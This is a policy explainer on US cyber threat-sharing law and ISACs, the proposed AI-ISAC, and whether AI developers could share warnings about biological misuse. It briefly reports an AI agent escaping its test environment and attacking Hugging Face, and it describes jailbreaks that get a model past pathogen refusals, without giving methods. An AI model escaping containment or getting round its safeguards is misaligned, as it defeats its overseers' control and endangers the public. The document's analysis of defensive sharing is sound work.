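# Cybersecurity information sharing as a model for AI-enabled biological threats, and the proposed AI-ISAC

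## How do US companies share cyber threat information, and what protects them?

US organisations use industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which date from the late 1990s, to warn one another and the government about attacks on their computer systems. A federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), shields companies that take part in this sharing from certain lawsuits and from competition law. Some policy analysts now want AI developers to share information in a similar way about people who try to use AI models to help make biological weapons. The US government has separately called for an ISAC for AI (an AI-ISAC), but it intended the centre to address AI-security threats to critical infrastructure, not biological threats.

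The cyber system exists because a company that learns about an attack often has little reason to warn the others that need to know. Suppose a bank catches a fraudulent email that installs malicious software. The attackers will probably send the same email to other banks that week, and a quick warning would let those banks block it. But the other banks bear the loss if the first bank stays quiet, and speaking up brings it little benefit and several risks. Customers may sue if the warning reveals a breach or contains their personal details. A regulator may start asking questions. Competitors that trade information about their operations may look like a cartel, and anything the bank gives a federal agency could become public through a records request.

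### The sector centres

The ISAC model dates from Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect critical infrastructure such as banking, power and telecommunications, most of which private companies own. The directive asked federal officials to encourage industry to create a centre that would gather reports of attacks, analyse them, remove sensitive details and share the results with companies and government. It left the centre's design to the private sector but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as a model.

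The directive described a single centre, but industries built their own. Financial firms opened theirs in 1999, and electricity, telecommunications and information technology companies followed within a few years. There are now more than two dozen centres. Most are non-profits that their members run and fund, usually through annual dues that rise with the size of the firm. Charges on the power industry fund the electricity centre, which is part of the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The centre for state and local governments relied on federal money for years, lost it at the end of September 2025 and switched to paid membership. ISAC members are generally companies or public bodies in the sector that have agreed to the centre's confidentiality rules.

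A warning passes through the system roughly as follows. From the malicious email, the bank's security team extracts the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the attached file, and the server that the software tries to contact. The team removes customers' names and posts the rest to the financial sector's ISAC, with a colour label showing how widely recipients may share it, from red (only the people in the exchange) to clear (anyone). Analysts at the centre compare the report with other members' reports, add context, and circulate it, without naming the bank if the bank prefers. Other members load the details into their firewalls and email filters, often automatically.

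The ISAC or the bank can also send the warning to the government. The main route is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that a participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its own security equipment, after which the machines exchange indicators in real time. CISA hides the submitter's identity, and its software holds back anything that looks like personal information until a human has reviewed it. Federal agencies also send warnings to companies. The Treasury Department, for instance, rewrites intelligence about threats to banks at an unclassified level so that banks can read it.

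### What the 2015 Act protects

ISACs had operated for more than fifteen years when Congress passed the 2015 Act to remove legal doubts that companies said discouraged them from sharing information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already stated in 2014 that properly designed cyber sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law, but their statement did not bind courts or prevent private lawsuits.

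The text stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, at sections 1501 to 1510. Its central provision allows a company to share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with any other company or with the government, for a cybersecurity purpose, notwithstanding any other law. Everything therefore turns on what those terms cover. The U.S. Code now keeps their definitions in section 650 of the same title. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

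- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic that seems to probe a network for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, or unusual activity that points to one
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into opening the way for an attacker
- the channels through which an attacker controls compromised machines
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker stole
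- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids its disclosure

A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat. The list is broad, but each item involves an attack on or through an information system, meaning computers and the data they hold. Whether the list could cover a warning about a biological threat is a separate legal question.

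Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. For example, it can share a criminal's email address but generally not the names of the customers who received the criminal's message. This requirement was a concession to the main worry in Congress in 2015, that the law would become a way for the government to collect private communications.

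In exchange, the company gets liability protection. Under section 1505, a court must promptly dismiss any suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. That is the only condition for sharing between companies, including through an ISAC. To share with the federal government, the company must also use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which accepts indicators by email, web form or automated connection. The exceptions are that a company may discuss with another agency an indicator it has already shared, and a regulated company may talk to its own regulator about a threat. The President can designate a second agency to run an additional channel, but not the Department of Defense or its National Security Agency. Companies can still report crimes to the FBI, but the immunity is tied to the Homeland Security channel.

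A similar antitrust exemption lets companies exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other against a cyber threat, for cybersecurity purposes. It covers only information that helps to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat to an information system or the data on it. It remains illegal for competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or swap customer lists, even at a meeting about cybersecurity.

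Other provisions apply once the government has the information. Agencies must not release it in response to federal or state public-records requests. Sharing it does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, so a company's lawyers do not lose the right to keep related documents out of court. Regulators may not use it to regulate any company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them, though they may draw on it when writing rules about the security of information systems. The limit on regulators matters a good deal to banks and power companies, whose regulators could otherwise treat any warning they shared as an admission of wrongdoing.

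The government may use shared indicators only for purposes on a closed list, but some of those purposes go beyond cybersecurity. Agencies may use an indicator to respond to "a specific threat of death" or of serious bodily or economic harm, "including a terrorist act or a use of a weapon of mass destruction," and to investigate and prosecute offences that arise from such a threat. For example, if a stolen file in a hacking case revealed a plot to release a pathogen, the government could act on it. These provisions govern only what officials may do with an indicator after a company has lawfully shared it. They do not expand what a company may share, so they do not protect a company that has evidence of such a plot but no related cyberattack.

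All of this is voluntary, and the 2015 Act does not require anyone to share information, warn others or act on a warning they receive. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, however, requires certain companies to tell the government about cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service treats the two laws as complements, with the 2015 Act supporting a continuous exchange in all directions that might prevent an attack, and the 2022 law producing occasional reports to the government about past attacks.

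### How well the exchange has worked

The best figures are for Automated Indicator Sharing, because the Act requires inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, to audit it. The figures below come from the Homeland Security inspector general's (DHS OIG) *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) and count indicators and defensive measures together.

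| Year | Indicators and measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.73 million | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.41 million | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.58 million | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.04 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.89 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.81 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.05 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.28 million | 18 | 87 |

The volume of indicators shared through CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to a September 2024 watchdog audit reported in FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Most of the drop came from a single federal partner, which had been supplying about nine million indicators and stopped taking part. The portion of the exchange reserved for federal agencies shrank by 99%.

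The recovery in 2024 is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason. One private cybersecurity platform joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Its share was about 4.4 million entries in each, which suggests that the same indicators went into both and that the total counts them twice. Without that firm, the 2024 total would be roughly 1.5 million, somewhat above 2023 and far below 2020. The number of participating organisations, which a single large supplier cannot inflate, fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, a small number for a free service open to the whole economy. DHS OIG blamed weak recruitment by CISA.

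The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of whether anyone can use them. An earlier DHS OIG audit had found limited progress on the quality of the information, and complaints about quality persisted. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the intelligence community's inspector general and six departmental counterparts, covers federal agencies' experience in 2023 and 2024. It found that, overall, sharing had improved and agencies generally sent and received information on time, but it also described problems. A Treasury security team received some warnings from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and it preferred to get Homeland Security's indicators through an outside aggregator. The Commerce Department found that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they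 were still relevant, and it used third-party software to supply that context. Energy Department officials described fatigue among industry partners who received too many indicators.

Justice Department officials told the same inspectors that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust problems, and that others feared business or regulatory consequences from cooperating with law enforcement. Congress had written an antitrust exemption and a limit on regulators into law about a decade earlier, but these protections evidently had not reassured every company's lawyers.

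The privacy record is better than critics feared in 2015. Agencies reported no improper sharing of personal information and no notices of failure to remove it, though this rests largely on what officials told the auditors. Senior prosecutors could not recall any criminal trial that used information shared under the Act as evidence. That counts against the fear that the law would become a back door for police surveillance, although the Justice Department does not track such cases.

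According to The Record, CISA could not tell auditors in 2024 what the exchange cost. It could give only totals for all its information sharing, which were $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022. By the 2025 audit, it had a figure for the exchange itself, an average of $1 million a month.

Private participants consulted by DHS OIG called the federal exchange useful and effective, but only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded, so satisfied users may well be overrepresented. Industry's broader case is for the Act rather than the exchange. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a November 2026 letter in which 35 business groups argued that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders must exchange warnings just as fast, which requires legal certainty. The argument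 is plausible, but it is a prediction by organisations whose members benefit from the Act's immunity, and the letter's quoted passages give no figures for attacks prevented.

The audits cover federal agencies and the federal exchange, so they miss much of the sharing among companies, which happens inside ISACs on members' portals, mailing lists and calls. A company could leave Automated Indicator Sharing and remain an active member of its sector's ISAC. The decline of the federal exchange is therefore good evidence that a government-run feed can lose participants even when it is free and the law protects its users, but much weaker evidence about ISACs.

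### Expiry and renewal

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and has since extended it only for short periods, through government funding bills. The protections first lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. The funding law that ended the shutdown in November revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. They lapsed again for a few days, until an appropriations act of 3 February extended them to 30 September 2026. Another stopgap bill then extended them to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). That was still the deadline on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

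Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the protections. Members of both parties and the Trump administration's cyber officials support a long extension, and the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year renewal, though the Senate version does not. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to come with a ban on government pressure on social media companies over what their users post. His complaint concerns past work on disinformation by the agency CISA, which shares an acronym with the Act, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) judged in October that the matter could well fall to the next Congress.

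The lapses were a rough test of how much the protections matter. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without them companies might share less and parts of the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding. Daniel also saw fewer alerts from CISA, but attributed this to cuts in staff and money.

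This is one informed person's impression, and the inspectors general's counts stop at the end of 2024, before either lapse. The lapses were also a mild test, because the first lasted about six weeks and the second a few days, most companies could expect Congress to restore the law, and whatever they had shared before the expiry kept its protection. Established members also still had their contracts, habits and trusted colleagues at other firms after the Act expired. A new group of companies with no history of sharing would have fewer of these to rely on, which fits Daniel's guess that newcomers felt the uncertainty most.

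## What is the proposed AI-ISAC, and what has become of it?

The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing warnings about AI and security, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had launched. A private body was using the same name by 2024, so a mention of "the AI-ISAC" does not by itself show that the government's centre exists.

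The plan proposes the AI-ISAC in one sentence. The centre would help the country's critical infrastructure sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence," according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security was to lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. CAISI is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, and the Office of the National Cyber Director advises the President on cybersecurity.

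The plan does not define "AI-security threat information," but the surrounding passage suggests a meaning. The passage concerns the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and it warns that operators who adopt AI expose those systems to attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Two companion recommendations ask Homeland Security to advise companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and federal agencies to tell companies about the AI vulnerabilities they know of, through existing cyber channels where possible. Power companies, banks and hospitals would therefore probably receive warnings about attacks on AI systems, and perhaps about attacks that use AI. The passage does not specify who would join, who would pay or whether AI developers would have to contribute anything.

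An earlier version of the idea gave developers a clearer role. In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group on AI, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, suggested that Congress explore whether the country needed an AI-focused ISAC. It would have served as an interface between AI companies and the federal government and helped monitor "AI risks," a much broader subject than infrastructure security.

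### Where the plan deals with biology

The Action Plan addresses biological threats separately from the AI-ISAC, with other tools. It warns that AI could open new ways for malicious people to synthesise harmful pathogens. Its remedies mostly concern companies that make DNA to order, because someone who wants to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence may need to buy the DNA from one of them.

The first remedy would require institutions that receive federal science funding to buy from suppliers that screen both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on the institutions' word. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, these elements mirror an executive order already in force, which had renewed a funding condition from the Biden administration.

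The second remedy would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy bring government and industry together to develop a way for DNA synthesis companies to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. The Center for Health Security connects this to split ordering, in which a customer buys a dangerous sequence in pieces. If the pieces come from different companies, each order may look harmless, and the pattern appears only when the companies compare records.

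That is quite close to what an ISAC does, and the same reasoning would apply to a person who spreads suspicious questions across several AI models. But the plan's mechanism is for DNA synthesis companies. It includes no stated role for an AI developer that bans a user for asking how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

The plan involves AI developers through CAISI, which it asks to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones. The government can use these evaluations to learn what a model is able to do, but they don't give other developers information about who is currently trying to misuse it.

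The administration did not order an AI-ISAC for biological threats, though other people propose extending the idea to cover them. The plan discusses biological misuse in a separate passage, which includes no AI-ISAC. Health care and public health are a critical infrastructure sector, and hospitals would bear much of the burden of an engineered outbreak, but it is still a strain to read the AI-ISAC passage as covering biology.

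### Does AI need its own centre?

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, pointed out that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC built around a technology that every sector uses rather than around one sector. The IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, thinks this is a mistake.

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing ISACs rather than creating one for AI, because AI is one of many tools an attacker might use. Phishing and customised malware are others, and neither has its own ISAC. An ISAC is useful partly because its analysts look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most, and a centre devoted to one tool could not easily do that. The paper adds that IT-ISAC members already discuss AI-related threats in dedicated forums, other sectors' centres monitor them too, and the centres exchange findings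 through a national council. The government can already use these channels to share any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks.

The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and government attention. Its argument is still good for the case it addresses, a company attacked by someone using AI. A hospital needs to know that a convincing fake email is circulating and how to block it, and it matters little whether a person or a model wrote the email.

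The best reply is that frontier AI developers hold information that no sector centre collects. The bank in the earlier example sees a fraudulent email when it arrives. The developer whose model wrote the email may be able to see which account requested it, what other requests came from that account, and how the user got round the model's safeguards. The gap is wider in biology, because someone who asks a model for help growing a pathogen has not attacked anyone's network, and so no victim has technical evidence to pass on. Until that person tries to buy materials, the developer may be the only organisation that has seen anything.

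This reply is persuasive, but it supports a forum in which AI developers compare what they see. That is closer to the Senate group's idea than to the service for infrastructure operators described in the Action Plan. The reply also doesn't show that the forum must be new or that the government should lead it. Developers could form a closed group inside the IT-ISAC, and several already exchange safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit.

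### The draft memo and the missing advisory council

The most recent official account of the AI-ISAC's progress dates from February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then the head of cybersecurity at CISA, said at a technology industry event that the administration was committed to the idea and wanted to "get that relationship right." He told reporters afterwards that a draft memo on how to set up the centre was circulating among agencies, that officials were considering a couple of options, and that there was no timeline.

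Andersen was taking care because a badly designed centre might lead the industry to create "a separate, parallel group" later. The leading developers had arguably done so already, since members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed to share information about threats. Cybersecurity Dive described a likely design in which AI companies would share warnings with each other and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to threats such as autonomous malware or flaws in AI models. Developers had now become contributors, as in the senators' version, but the examples still all concerned cybersecurity rather than biology.

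Officials also had the more basic problem of how to hold confidential discussions with industry. The law generally requires open meetings and public records when a federal agency seeks collective advice from outsiders. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council exempted discussions about infrastructure security from those rules so that companies could speak frankly about their weaknesses. Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025, a few months before the Action Plan proposed a centre that would depend on such discussions.

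The department's successor to the council is called ANCHOR-CI. While it was still in development, Andersen said that, unlike the old council, it would reflect the importance of cybersecurity, and that CISA could use it to convene groups on particular topics, such as undersea cables. It was also meant to give a voice to infrastructure operators that previously had no clear place. That might help AI developers, because AI is not an official critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urged the government in August 2026 to make it one, with CISA as the lead agency. However, the report's stated aim was to protect models and data centres from cyber threats.

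Andersen did not mention biology as a topic for the new framework, although nothing in the description would prevent CISA from convening a group on it. ANCHOR-CI provides a legal setting for meetings. Unlike an ISAC, it does not collect and distribute warnings. It also would not give a company immunity from lawsuits over what it shared.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

While the memo circulated, the White House ordered the creation of a different body, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". AI models had become good enough to find software vulnerabilities in large numbers, which helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure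 operators that chose to take part. The National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director were to advise.

The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants don't all scan the same software, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which are most urgent, and helps distribute the patches. In July the White House (2026) announced it under the name Gold Eagle and said it had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, though the announcement gave no figures. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch that month of a "coordination group" that appears to be the same body.

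Gold Eagle does some of what people expected from an AI-ISAC, since AI developers and infrastructure operators exchange security information through it with the government's help. But developers contribute what their models have found in other people's software. The order does not call for reports of what their users have tried to do, the information that matters most for biological misuse.

The order does not cover biology. Its section on testing new models invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, but the section applies only to a "covered frontier model." Officials decide which models qualify by measuring their cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

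### The White House task force

These initiatives first covered biology in October 2026. On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force decided to ask the President's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI. The report will cover three areas, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications," meaning applications that can be used for both good and harm (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

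The task force is also planning an information-sharing system. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for building it. AI developers would use it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. A jailbreak that made a model give detailed help with a pathogen would seem to qualify, even if no one had hacked anything. Of all the federal initiatives since the Action Plan, this one comes closest to covering biological threat information from AI developers.

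It would work differently from an ISAC, however. Developers would send information to the government, but there is no sign yet that the government would share any in return or pass reports on to other developers. The task force's leaders also warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, although, according to Stan, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. ISACs rely on members believing that reporting is safe and worthwhile. A company that expects a reprimand may delay its report until its lawyers have reviewed it.

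The administration had reasons for impatience, since voluntary disclosure had not worked very well. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment over the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and some became public only because independent researchers discovered them.

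CISA had no visible part in the task force. Geller (2026) noted its absence in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after the announcement, and it was still missing from public discussion of the group a month later. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* thought this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. The agency had already been weakened. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), published in May, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on AI and cyber threats.

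This is a bad sign for the AI-ISAC, because CISA is the Homeland Security agency that was explaining the plans for it in February. It isn't conclusive, since CISA takes part in Gold Eagle and an agency can work on a memo without appearing at a White House event. But the most active work on reporting by AI developers has moved to a group led by intelligence and defence officials, who may see less need for the centre the Action Plan described.

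When the task force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also considered how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences," in the words of The Express Tribune. That account does not mention biology, though the drafters of a standard for "safety incidents" could choose to include biological misuse.

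A statement the next day gave more detail about the offer to operators. The task force would encourage regulators to be lenient for at least 12 months with organisations hit by AI-powered cyberattacks, because strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing." Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, thought this was sensible in the short term, since it would be perverse to punish a company for defences that were adequate a year ago, but wanted policy that also pushed companies to adapt.

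The offer does very little to protect AI developers that have biological warnings to share. It is a request to regulators, so it cannot stop a customer from suing. It also covers only victims of cyberattacks, which excludes a developer reporting a user's attempt to make a pathogen. Protecting that developer would require a statute, and the obvious candidate is the 2015 Act, which Congress has extended only to 11 December.

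## Would the 2015 Act's protections cover AI developers sharing biological threat information?

The 2015 Act would probably protect only a small part of what an AI developer could share about a user who seems to want a biological weapon. A technical description of how the user got around the model's safeguards is the most likely to be protected, but even that is uncertain. Sharing the rest isn't necessarily illegal, but the developer would be subject to ordinary privacy, defamation and competition law, without the immunity a bank gets when it shares the address behind a malicious email.

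### A worked case

Suppose a developer finds that a user asked its model for help with a dangerous pathogen and, after several refusals, got the model to answer. The developer bans the account, but remarks in the conversation suggest that the user has moved to a rival's model. The developer could give the rival the account details, the method used to bypass the safeguards, the conversation itself, and its biologists' finding that the model gave real help with a difficult step.

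Information counts as a cyber threat indicator only if it describes something on the Act's list, and most of that list depends on the term "cybersecurity threat". The Act defines this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes an action that only violates a consumer service's terms.

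The account details probably fail this test. The user threatened people rather than computers, and did so by asking questions of a service they were allowed to use. The developer banned the user for breaching its usage policy, which is close to what the Act excludes. If the user had logged in with stolen passwords, the account details would help identify an intruder, and the developer could share them as any hacked company could, regardless of what the intruder wanted to ask about.

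The method of getting round the safeguards has a better chance of being covered, because the list includes methods of defeating a "security control". But the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, as a firewall does. A model's refusal to discuss pathogens protects the public from the model's answers, and the system keeps running normally when the refusal fails. The text of the Act doesn't settle the matter, though, and the developer's lawyers could argue that a model has lost its integrity if a user can make it ignore its instructions. Their argument would be stronger if the same trick also unlocked help with hacking, as a general-purpose jailbreak might, since it would then be a tool for attacking information systems too.

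Most of the conversation seems to fall outside the Act. The developer might be able to share the few lines that show the jailbreak, but the questions about the pathogen don't describe an attack on any system. The biologists' finding falls most clearly outside the Act, because a model that is good at biology is working as designed, and there is no attacker or vulnerability for an indicator to describe. Yet a rival with a similar model might value that finding more than anything else the developer could share.

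Specialists disagree about how far the Act covers AI risks in general. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the Act may cover some sharing about AI threats but that companies can't be sure which. It notes that Homeland Security's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, takes the narrower view that the Act does not cover current AI risks. CNAS is mainly concerned with AI-driven cyberattacks, where its reading is reasonable. The narrower view looks right for biology, except possibly for jailbreaks. Uncertain protection is also of little use to a company lawyer who has to approve a warning the same day.

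### What other law allows

Without the 2015 Act, the main federal rule is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications may disclose them. Under its emergency exception, a company may voluntarily give a government agency the contents of messages and account records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A company that relies on the exception in good faith has a defence if the user sues.

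That would cover a user who described a plan to release a pathogen next week. It fits less well when a user has asked worrying questions for a month but might be a careless graduate student, because it is hard to say that anything requires disclosure "without delay".

The exception also doesn't cover disclosures to the rival. The 1986 law lets a company give account records, such as a name or network address, to another private company, but generally not the contents of messages unless the user consents or another exception applies. A developer might argue that users consented by accepting its terms of service, or that the law doesn't cover chatbot conversations because Congress wrote it with email and data storage in mind. Both arguments are too uncertain to rely on casually, and state privacy laws and the developer's own privacy policy would still apply.

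So the developer in the example could probably tell the FBI everything if the danger looked imminent. It could probably give the rival the jailbreak, the biologists' finding and, with more risk, the account details. The conversation would be the hardest to share. If the user was a legitimate virologist whom the rival had also banned, the developer might face a claim for defamation or breach of privacy, and it could not count on the prompt dismissal that the 2015 Act guarantees for cyber indicators.

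### What developers share now

Some developers have gone ahead under a private agreement. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed what the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as a voluntary arrangement, with a scope limited to major risks to national security and public safety. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may exchange information about:

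- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about potential attackers
- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, including those related to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

This list fits the worked case much better than the Act's list. The jailbreak belongs in the first category and the biologists' finding in the last. The account details fit the threats category if the user manipulated the model, but perhaps not if the model answered without being manipulated. The Forum restricts the information to its members, but its public descriptions don't include detailed rules on what a recipient may do with it.

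The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop material on biological and cyber risks from dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose), including documents on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. This is good evidence that competitors can share biological threat information under existing law, but weak evidence that the sharing prevents harm, because the update doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a warning that helped stop a user.

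The agreement is also limited by the Forum's membership. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the Forum. If the banned user had moved to one of those companies, that company would not have received the warning under the agreement. The Forum said in February that it intended to test sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI developers.

A private agreement also can't bind outsiders. Six companies can agree on confidentiality rules among themselves, but they can't take away a user's right to sue or exempt themselves from competition law.

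### How much does antitrust law get in the way?

The best public evidence comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Meserole was discussing adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission, copying much of the competing model's ability but not its safeguards. In the transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Meserole said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

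This is sworn testimony from someone who organises the conversations, so it deserves some weight. But countering distillation raises harder antitrust questions than sharing information about biological threats. To stop distillation, rivals might have to agree to cut off the same customers or hold back the same products, and courts are generally suspicious of such agreements. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak requires no such agreement, since each company decides for itself how to respond. The Forum's members evidently felt able to work together on biological risks while avoiding discussion of how to counter distillation. Antitrust worries would probably matter more if developers wanted a common blacklist of users, which could look like a boycott.

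The other evidence that lawyers are holding researchers back is mostly second-hand. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record meetings. It also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, and a company that doesn't want to help a competitor has an incentive to blame the law.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Antitrust law hasn't stopped the companies from talking, but it may still slow them down, for example if a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak has to wait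 for a lawyer before calling a counterpart at another company.

### The precedent of 2014

Supporters of new legislation cite the cybersecurity precedent. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reassured companies about antitrust law because lawyers had advised some of them against sharing cyber threat information with competitors. According to a Just Security article, companies remained uncertain, and Congress put the antitrust exemption into law 20 months later. The article suggests that the statute made the rules far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what companies could legally do.

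The history only partly supports the argument. Congress had several reasons to act in 2015, including companies' fear of lawsuits over privacy and disclosed breaches, so the 2015 Act doesn't prove that the antitrust statement had failed. The exemption also didn't end companies' antitrust fears, which Justice Department officials were still describing to inspectors about a decade later. A statute probably reassures lawyers more than a statement does, but some will remain nervous under either.

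AI developers have less official guidance than cyber defenders had in 2014. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security noted in August that they had issued nothing on AI security.

Many antitrust specialists think guidance would be enough. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts in November about agreements to slow the release of AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that existing law would be adequate if the agencies explained how they would apply it. Several panellists suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. In written testimony,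 *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) also asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on whether information they give to agencies could become public.

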